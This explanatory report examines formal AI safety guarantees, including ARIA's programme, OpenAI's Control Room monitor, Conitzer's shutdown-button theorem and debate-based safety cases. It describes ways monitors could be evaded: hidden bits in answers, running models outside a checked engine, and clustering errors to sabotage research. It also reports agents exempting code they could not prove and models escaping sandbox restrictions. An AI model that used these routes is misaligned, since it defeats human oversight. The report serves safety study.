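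Supporters recommend the method for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and accept that it doesn't suit chatbots. They argue that many narrow applications could together cover a lot of useful work.

They also propose a way to protect people from an AI that might hide a message in its answer. If the verifier accepts only one solution to a problem, the AI can either give that solution or decline to answer, so it can communicate at most one bit, the equivalent of a single yes or no. But if 1,023 grid schedules are acceptable, the AI has 1,024 options, including declining, and can communicate 10 bits each time. This protection is strongest for problems with one acceptable answer, such as calculating a number, but most useful tasks have many.

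Restricting the method to narrow tasks makes it more feasible, but it also weakens the original argument for it. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs because of the danger from AI systems that can hack, persuade and plan in any area. A proof about a grid controller protects people from that controller's mistakes, but it doesn't stop an AI on another machine from persuading a grid engineer to reveal a password.

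Even in software, proving that a program won't damage other systems is far harder than proving that it works correctly. A program that sends a database only ordinary, permitted requests might still trigger an unknown bug in it. To rule this out, the proof would need an accurate model of every system the program can reach. OpenAI's agents escaped through this kind of unexpected use of a permitted service.

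Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified tools would replace general AI for long. Companies would keep using neural networks because ordinary software can't match them at what they do best. Someone could also easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and sending each answer to a robot. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that hardware everywhere would block unproven programs. This would require the global standards they call for. It would also require replacing existing chips, which even FlexHEG's supporters expect to take years.

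The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers and talks suggest. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification in a portfolio of methods, and Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a portfolio. They disagree about whether anyone can build a sound and useful model of a complicated physical or social system in time. A working example could settle this, which arguments alone are unlikely to do.

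### The unpickable lock

One proposed example is a mechanical lock that can be proved impossible to pick. An unskilled burglar can open many front-door locks by inserting a specially filed "bump key" and tapping it with a mallet. A better design might physically separate the part that senses the key's shape from the part that checks whether it is correct, so that an attacker couldn't feel how close a guess was.

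In the online discussion of *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a sceptic proposed terms for a bet on such a lock. The sceptic would win unless, by the end of 2026, somebody had formally proved that a lock design could not be picked mechanically and at least three physical copies of it existed. A supporter of Guaranteed Safe AI said they would like to take the bet.

This would be a good test because a lock is far simpler than a cell or a city, yet the proof would have to apply to a physical object. It would need limits on how much the parts vary, bend and wear, and on which tools an attacker can fit through the keyhole. It wouldn't have to cover drilling, since the terms concern only picking. The three copies matter because a proof about a design applies to a manufactured lock only if that lock matches the design.

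### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, directed by Dalrymple, with a budget of £59 million over three to five years. One track, TA1, develops tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Another, TA2, was to fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI systems that would use those tools. The programme originally aimed to control cyber-physical systems, in which software operates physical equipment.

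In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting applicants for the second phase of TA2, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop. He had already concluded that he would probably select none of the applicants, and when a colleague suggested stopping at once, he agreed.

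Claude's proofs about software libraries and Google DeepMind's work on Signal have since supported his forecast about proofs. A specialised team might have done useful work, but it would have had to compete with models on which companies spend far more than ARIA's whole budget. The proofs and the Signal work concern only software, so they don't show that AI can produce trustworthy models of physical equipment or of people.

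ARIA decided to expand TA1 instead. It now intends the tools to help people verify software and hardware, audit systems of several AI agents, and check less formal kinds of knowledge. ARIA plans to release them as open source, so that AI companies can also use them to train models. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Philipp's experience suggests a limit, since his agents marked code as exempt when they couldn't prove it.

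Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration is a formally verified firewall, a device that controls which messages can pass between networks. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. About a decade ago, HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, showed that formal verification can make software meaningfully more secure. Dalrymple hopes that AI will make such work faster and cheaper. In November 2025, the firewall was still a plan, and ARIA reported no completed proof.

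It is much easier to specify what a firewall must do than what makes a power grid safe. Engineers could, for instance, require the firewall to pass a command only if it is signed with an approved operator's key. The firewall can check that from the data it receives, so the proof needs no model of turbines or human behaviour. But if an attacker steals a key, or an operator makes a mistake, the firewall could follow this rule and still pass a command that causes a blackout.

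The change of direction could mean that AI improved quickly enough to make the machine-learning track unnecessary. It could also mean that the programme has retreated from the physical world to problems that people already know how to specify.

ARIA's account clearly supports the first as the reason for stopping TA2. ARIA doesn't say that modelling physical systems had proved too difficult, and it presents the new plan as broader than the old one. The list of possible uses has grown. Dalrymple justifies the new applications by saying that the programme needs results sooner, because AI may change society earlier than he had expected, and that people will need tools to oversee AI systems that do research on their own. He adds that feedback comes much faster in information technology.

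The second reading is an inference from the choice of a firewall, and it reasonably describes the first demonstration. Faster feedback is also a reason to prefer problems with clear specifications, but the interview doesn't show that difficulty with specifications caused the change. A successful firewall would be valuable and would add to the record of proven software that began with systems such as seL4. But it wouldn't test whether people can model the outside world well enough to prove what an AI will do to it, which is the claim that distinguishes Guaranteed Safe AI from ordinary formal verification.

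## What the cases share, and a procedure for assessing a new claim

Each of the eight kinds of guarantee, from seL4 to Guaranteed Safe AI, depends heavily on at least one assumption that its proof can't establish, as does ARIA's planned firewall. The table gives an example of each kind. The properties for attestation and throttling are claims about how hardware works that nobody has proved mathematically.

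| Guarantee | Property proven or claimed | Controlled system | Assumption that carries most weight | Evidence for it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | The C code does only what its specification allows | The programs on one computer | The processor works as its manual describes | Tests and years of use, though researchers have found leaks in many processors | One program can learn another's secrets |
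| ACAS Xu networks | The advice meets a condition for every input in a region | An aircraft | Advice that meets the conditions keeps aircraft apart | Simulated encounters, but Bak and Tran found collisions in the prototype | Aircraft can collide although every proof is correct |
| Safe following distance | The rear car never hits the car in front | A self-driving car | The car can brake at the assumed rate | Brake tests on known surfaces | The cars can collide |
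| Bayesian guardrail | With high probability, the estimated risk is never too low | An AI agent | The true theory is among the guardrail's hypotheses | None outside artificial experiments | The guardrail can approve a harmful action |
| Attestation | A valid report comes from a genuine chip that loaded the stated software | A rented server | Only the chip can use its signing key | The supposed cost of an attack, which TEE.fail cut to under $1,000 | Forged reports pass every check |
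| Throttled chip | No software can disable the throttle | An AI model on the chip | Something detects dangerous work in time | None, because the designers leave detection to others | Dangerous work runs at full speed |
| Airlock | No tool call breaks the contract | An AI agent | The tool models include every effect of each tool | People's review of each model | The agent can overspend while the records show that it hasn't |
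| Guaranteed Safe AI | The AI meets its specification in a world model | An AI and whatever it can affect | The world model allows for everything that could really happen | No complete example yet | An approved plan can cause harm |

### Which assumptions can anyone check?

Engineers can test some of these assumptions directly, for example by measuring how hard a car brakes on wet asphalt. Sometimes they can remove an assumption altogether, as the seL4 team did when it checked the compiled kernel instead of trusting the compiler.

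*Containment Verification* (2026) describes proofs that an AI agent's actions stay within a boundary. Like Mashin's theorems, these proofs are about a mathematical model and not the running program, which here is written in Python. The paper compares this limitation to seL4's exclusion of hardware faults, but the Python program needs much more testing than that comparison suggests. Processors rarely go wrong in ordinary use, whereas random tests of Mashin's software soon found a mismatch.

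Other assumptions are choices about which adversaries to resist. Intel excludes attackers with physical access to a server, and Ma and Forzani exclude attackers who can alter a chip's circuits. No test can refute such a choice, but it may be wrong for some customers, such as those who distrust the data centre's staff.

Nobody knows how to check the main assumptions behind the Bayesian guardrail and Guaranteed Safe AI. Training a world model on observations doesn't avoid the problem, because people still have to check the trained model against reality, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, acknowledges that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most capable AI systems behave.

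### Six steps for a new claim

Anyone can assess a new claim by working through these steps in order:

1. Restate the claim in the form "for all X, under A, property P".
2. Compare P with the requirement.
3. Decide whether P is a safety property, an average, or a limit that some process approaches.
4. List the assumptions about the controlled system, the adversary, complete mediation and the verifier.
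5. Find the evidence for each assumption, and who produced it.
6. Work out what happens if each assumption is false, and whether anyone would notice.

OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November 2026, is a useful example because its designers describe it in some detail. It can cut off an AI model's output during research if a monitor detects a problem. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job has an ID, and that whenever a job needs output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room whether that job may continue.

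The restated claim is that for every research job that uses the inference engine, the model produces no output for the job more than 35 seconds after Control Room receives a request to stop it, provided that the engine and Control Room work correctly.

The requirement is that AI agents do no harm during research, but P covers only what happens after the request. An agent can act freely until a monitor notices something. At 50 tokens per second, it could also produce another 1,750 tokens during the delay, enough for many commands.

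This comparison is harder if a program has translated the requirement into logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations tend to be well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so the reader should check the formal statement itself.

Control Room's P is a safety property, since any output after the deadline violates it at an identifiable moment. If P is an average, the reader should ask which cases go into it and whether an attacker can choose them. If P is a limit, the reader should ask how long the process takes and what can happen in the meantime. Even a safety property of single actions may not make a whole task safe. The survey cites an experiment in which blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely.

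Control Room's assumptions include the following:

- For the controlled system, cutting off the model's output stops the harm. A program that the agent has already started might keep running.
- For the adversary, an agent can't use the ID of another job that is still allowed to run.
- For complete mediation, every research model runs through the inference engine. An agent that copied a model to another machine could run it there without any check.
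- For the verifier, the monitors recognise dangerous behaviour. In a mathematical guarantee, the verifier would be the program that checks the proof.

A supplier that claims its verifier can settle every case has either restricted the cases or made a mistake. Turing's argument is one reason, and *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives another, that a single case can contain more information than the verifier's formal system can handle.

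The figure of 35 seconds comes from OpenAI and may be accurate, but outsiders can't check it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the same problem with OpenAI's published measurements of its models' progress, which come from the company's internal code. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to material such as source code and monitoring systems. Their findings should carry more weight than OpenAI's own, although OpenAI still grants the access. Evidence can also have value despite a financial link. Intel paid for the study by Koopman and colleagues, which found collisions that Mobileye's formula missed.

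If Control Room breaks down, the inference engine refuses all requests. This failure is safe, and researchers would soon notice it because their work would stop. But if somebody ran a model outside the engine, Control Room would not show it. Silent failures like this deserve the most attention, because people keep relying on the guarantee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations missed and that were discovered only during a limited internal trial of the model.

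### Adding up the doubts

Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most b if n assumptions all hold, and let pᵢ be the probability that assumption i is false. Harm can occur while every assumption holds, which has a probability of at most b, or while at least one is false, which has a probability of at most the sum of the pᵢ. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ b + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If b is one in a billion and each of five assumptions has a 2% chance of being false, the total is 10.0000001%. The inequality holds even if the assumptions' failures are related. If they are independent, the chance that at least one assumption is false is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, which is almost the same.

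Lowering the proven bound to one in a trillion, or even zero, would still leave a total of about 10%. Halving the doubt about one assumption would reduce it to 9%.

The 10% is a ceiling and not an estimate, because a false assumption doesn't always lead to harm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give an exact formula. They were studying reports on whether particle accelerators could destroy the world, and A means that a report's argument is sound:

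P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Similarly, if a false assumption led to harm only one time in 100, the 10% above would fall to about 0.1%, still a million times the proven bound.

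The individual probabilities are mostly matters of judgement, but past error rates suggest what is realistic. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply dosing errors in about 1–2% of drug administrations, and a sample of papers in two leading journals in which roughly 11% of the statistical results were flawed. The people involved had good reasons to be careful, so a 2% doubt about an untested assumption is not especially pessimistic.

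Such estimates are too low when there is an adversary. Suppose an assumption fails in 2% of ordinary situations, and an attacker can try 100 independent situations. The chance that it fails in at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The attacker also needs only one of the five assumptions to fail and will concentrate on the weakest.

An adversary also makes a false assumption more likely to lead to harm. A flaw in a proof checker might do no harm for years if people only trigger it by accident, but an attacker who finds it will use it. The inequality still holds when there is an attacker, but only if each pᵢ allows for everything the attacker might try. Nobody has failure statistics for attackers more capable than any so far.

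Ord and colleagues add that a second argument reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. Two guarantees that rely on the same type of processor are only partly independent, like two car sensors that fog affects at once.

### A theorem about an AI that tries to shut itself down

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores an unusual response, which other researchers had also suggested. Developers would make being switched off the AI's main goal and give it useful work as a secondary goal to pursue while it can't achieve the first.

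The AI would run inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI close to dangerous abilities could escape it and reach a button that shuts the AI down. The outer one is as strong as possible. For example, if unrestricted web access would be dangerous, developers could create a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that reached the web could then immediately achieve its main goal, being shut down, by visiting that site.

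Conitzer describes an AI by its capabilities vector, a list of scores for its various abilities. He assumes that for every dangerous vector c there is a lower vector a such that:

- (a) any AI with the abilities in a, or greater ones, can get out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) developers will at some point try an AI with a vector b between a and c, and will finish evaluating it before they try more powerful ones;
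- (c) that AI will immediately get out and press the button;
- (d) developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The theorem is that developers will never create an AI with a dangerous vector. Suppose they did create one, with vector c. By (a) and (b), they would already have tried a weaker AI that could get out of the inner sandbox. By (c), that weaker AI would have pressed the button, and by (d), the developers would have stopped before creating the AI with vector c, which contradicts the supposition that they created it.

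In the standard form, X is every dangerous vector, A is the four assumptions, and P is that developers never create an AI with such a vector. In the theorem, a weaker AI shuts itself down, not the dangerous one as the name "safety valve" suggests. People take the shutdown as a warning and don't build the dangerous AI, so the button can't protect anyone if people ignore the warning.

P seems close to the requirement because Conitzer defines "dangerous" very broadly, to include escaping from the outer sandbox, manipulating people, creating more AIs and "anything else that would be dangerous". This definition closes most of the specification gap, but it makes (a) much harder to satisfy, since developers have to provide a way out for dangers that nobody has thought of. P also leaves out a harm that Conitzer himself discusses, that people might come to depend on an AI that works well for years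 and then finds its way to the button.

P is a safety property and the theorem is worst-case, so the guarantee has the strongest possible form. The proof is short enough to check by hand. The guarantee's value therefore depends on the four assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence | If it is false | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Every dangerous ability comes after a way out | None, since nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities | The AI becomes dangerous without being able to reach the button | Probably not, because it keeps working like a harmless AI |
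| (b) Developers try an AI that can get out but isn't yet dangerous | Past progress, which may not rule out a sudden jump | A dangerous AI arrives without warning | Possibly only after it does harm |
| (c) The AI presses the button at once | Very little | The AI delays, or does something else first | Not if it hides its ability to get out |
| (d) Developers stop | Pauses by AI companies in 2026 | Developers create stronger AI despite the warning | People at the company would, but outsiders might not |

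Assumption (a) is a form of complete mediation, because it requires every path to a dangerous ability to first pass a point where the AI can reach the button. If there are 20 dangerous abilities, and developers have an independent 5% chance of forgetting to provide such a point for each, they have a 64% chance of forgetting at least one. Conitzer replies that another ability might emerge first and trigger the shutdown anyway, but he accepts that this would be luck.

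He also gives several reasons to doubt (c). If earlier training taught the AI to complete every task, it might postpone the shutdown until it had finished its secondary goal. It might also pursue the right goal only in situations that its developers can evaluate. He cites a study of game-playing agents trained to be curious. Dying only sent them back to the start of the game, but they learned to avoid it because they had already seen the start so often. Those agents were far simpler than the AI in the theorem, but they show how a system can learn to avoid an ending without being given that goal.

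If (a) is false, the shutdown goal could even make the AI more dangerous than it would be without that goal. An AI that can't reach the button has a reason to gain power to reach it, and Conitzer notes that it might make major changes in the world to help its plan succeed.

OpenAI's behaviour offers some evidence about (d). After an AI model in training got past a restriction on internet access in September 2026, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These are real sacrifices, and they show that a developer may stop after a warning. But (d) has no end date, and 11 days is very short by comparison. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained of the competitive disadvantage and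 didn't know whether other companies apply comparable standards. Conitzer worries that developers would respond to each shutdown by making the inner sandbox a little stronger and trying again.

The theorem also applies only to developers who adopt the scheme. Another company, or a thief with a copy of the model, could leave out the shutdown goal.

The most awkward problem is that an unpressed button could mean either that the AI is too weak to get out or that (a) or (c) is false. People would probably trust the system more with each quiet month, even though they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

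Since the theorem allows no harm if the assumptions hold, b is zero. Someone who gave each assumption a 10% chance of being false would get a ceiling of 40% on the probability that developers create a dangerous AI. Conitzer openly calls the assumptions "rather strong", says that his purpose is "not to convince us that all will be well", and recommends the technique only alongside others. His assessment is fair. The theorem's assumptions are a good list of what developers should investigate, but the theorem would be a poor reason to build a more capable AI.

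### Recording assumptions in an assurance case

Conitzer needed only four assumptions, but a real system may have dozens, with different evidence for each. Engineers keep track of them in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system has some important property in a particular setting. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

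The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has published a detailed example for AI, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). It describes a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent to do research in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. To prevent this, the company trains it through debates between two AI systems, with rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy.

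The case starts with a claim that the system is safe and breaks it down into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. It also records defeaters, which are statements that would undermine the argument if they were true. The four main claims are:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Its error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
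4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

This layout makes it hard to present convergence as safety, because a theorem that training converges could support only the first claim. The second would still need its own evidence.

It also makes missing evidence easy to see. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box blank for the claim that small errors in the judges' inputs don't change the result of a debate. They leave another blank for the claim that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong. (Exploration hacking means that a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them.)

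The fourth claim shows why the type of property matters. Suppose each research run consists of 1,000 actions, the agent makes errors in 0.1% of them, and sabotage takes 10 bad actions in one run. The agent then averages one error per run, and if errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in the same run is about one in nine million. But the average would be the same with 10 errors in every tenth run and none in the others, and an agent that intended sabotage would have reason to group its errors this way. Buhl and colleagues therefore have the company reset the data centre after each run, and list coordination between runs as a defeater. They also restrict the case to settings where a few errors can't do much damage, and conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques".

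Many safety cases are less candid. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which people use a safety case merely to approve a decision they have already made. They criticise AI researchers for concentrating on the moment of release. In aviation, engineers begin the safety case with the design and maintain it until the aircraft is retired. The aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence.

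AI companies are starting to use safety cases earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines don't cover how the company or its customers use a model after training. Raj reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which AI agents run. Software can check that a job has an approved case, but people still have to check whether the case's assumptions are true.

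*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends estimating the probability of each defeater and having "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company look for defeaters its staff have missed. It found no standard guidelines for how AI developers should measure confidence in a safety case, so two companies could examine the same evidence and report very different probabilities.
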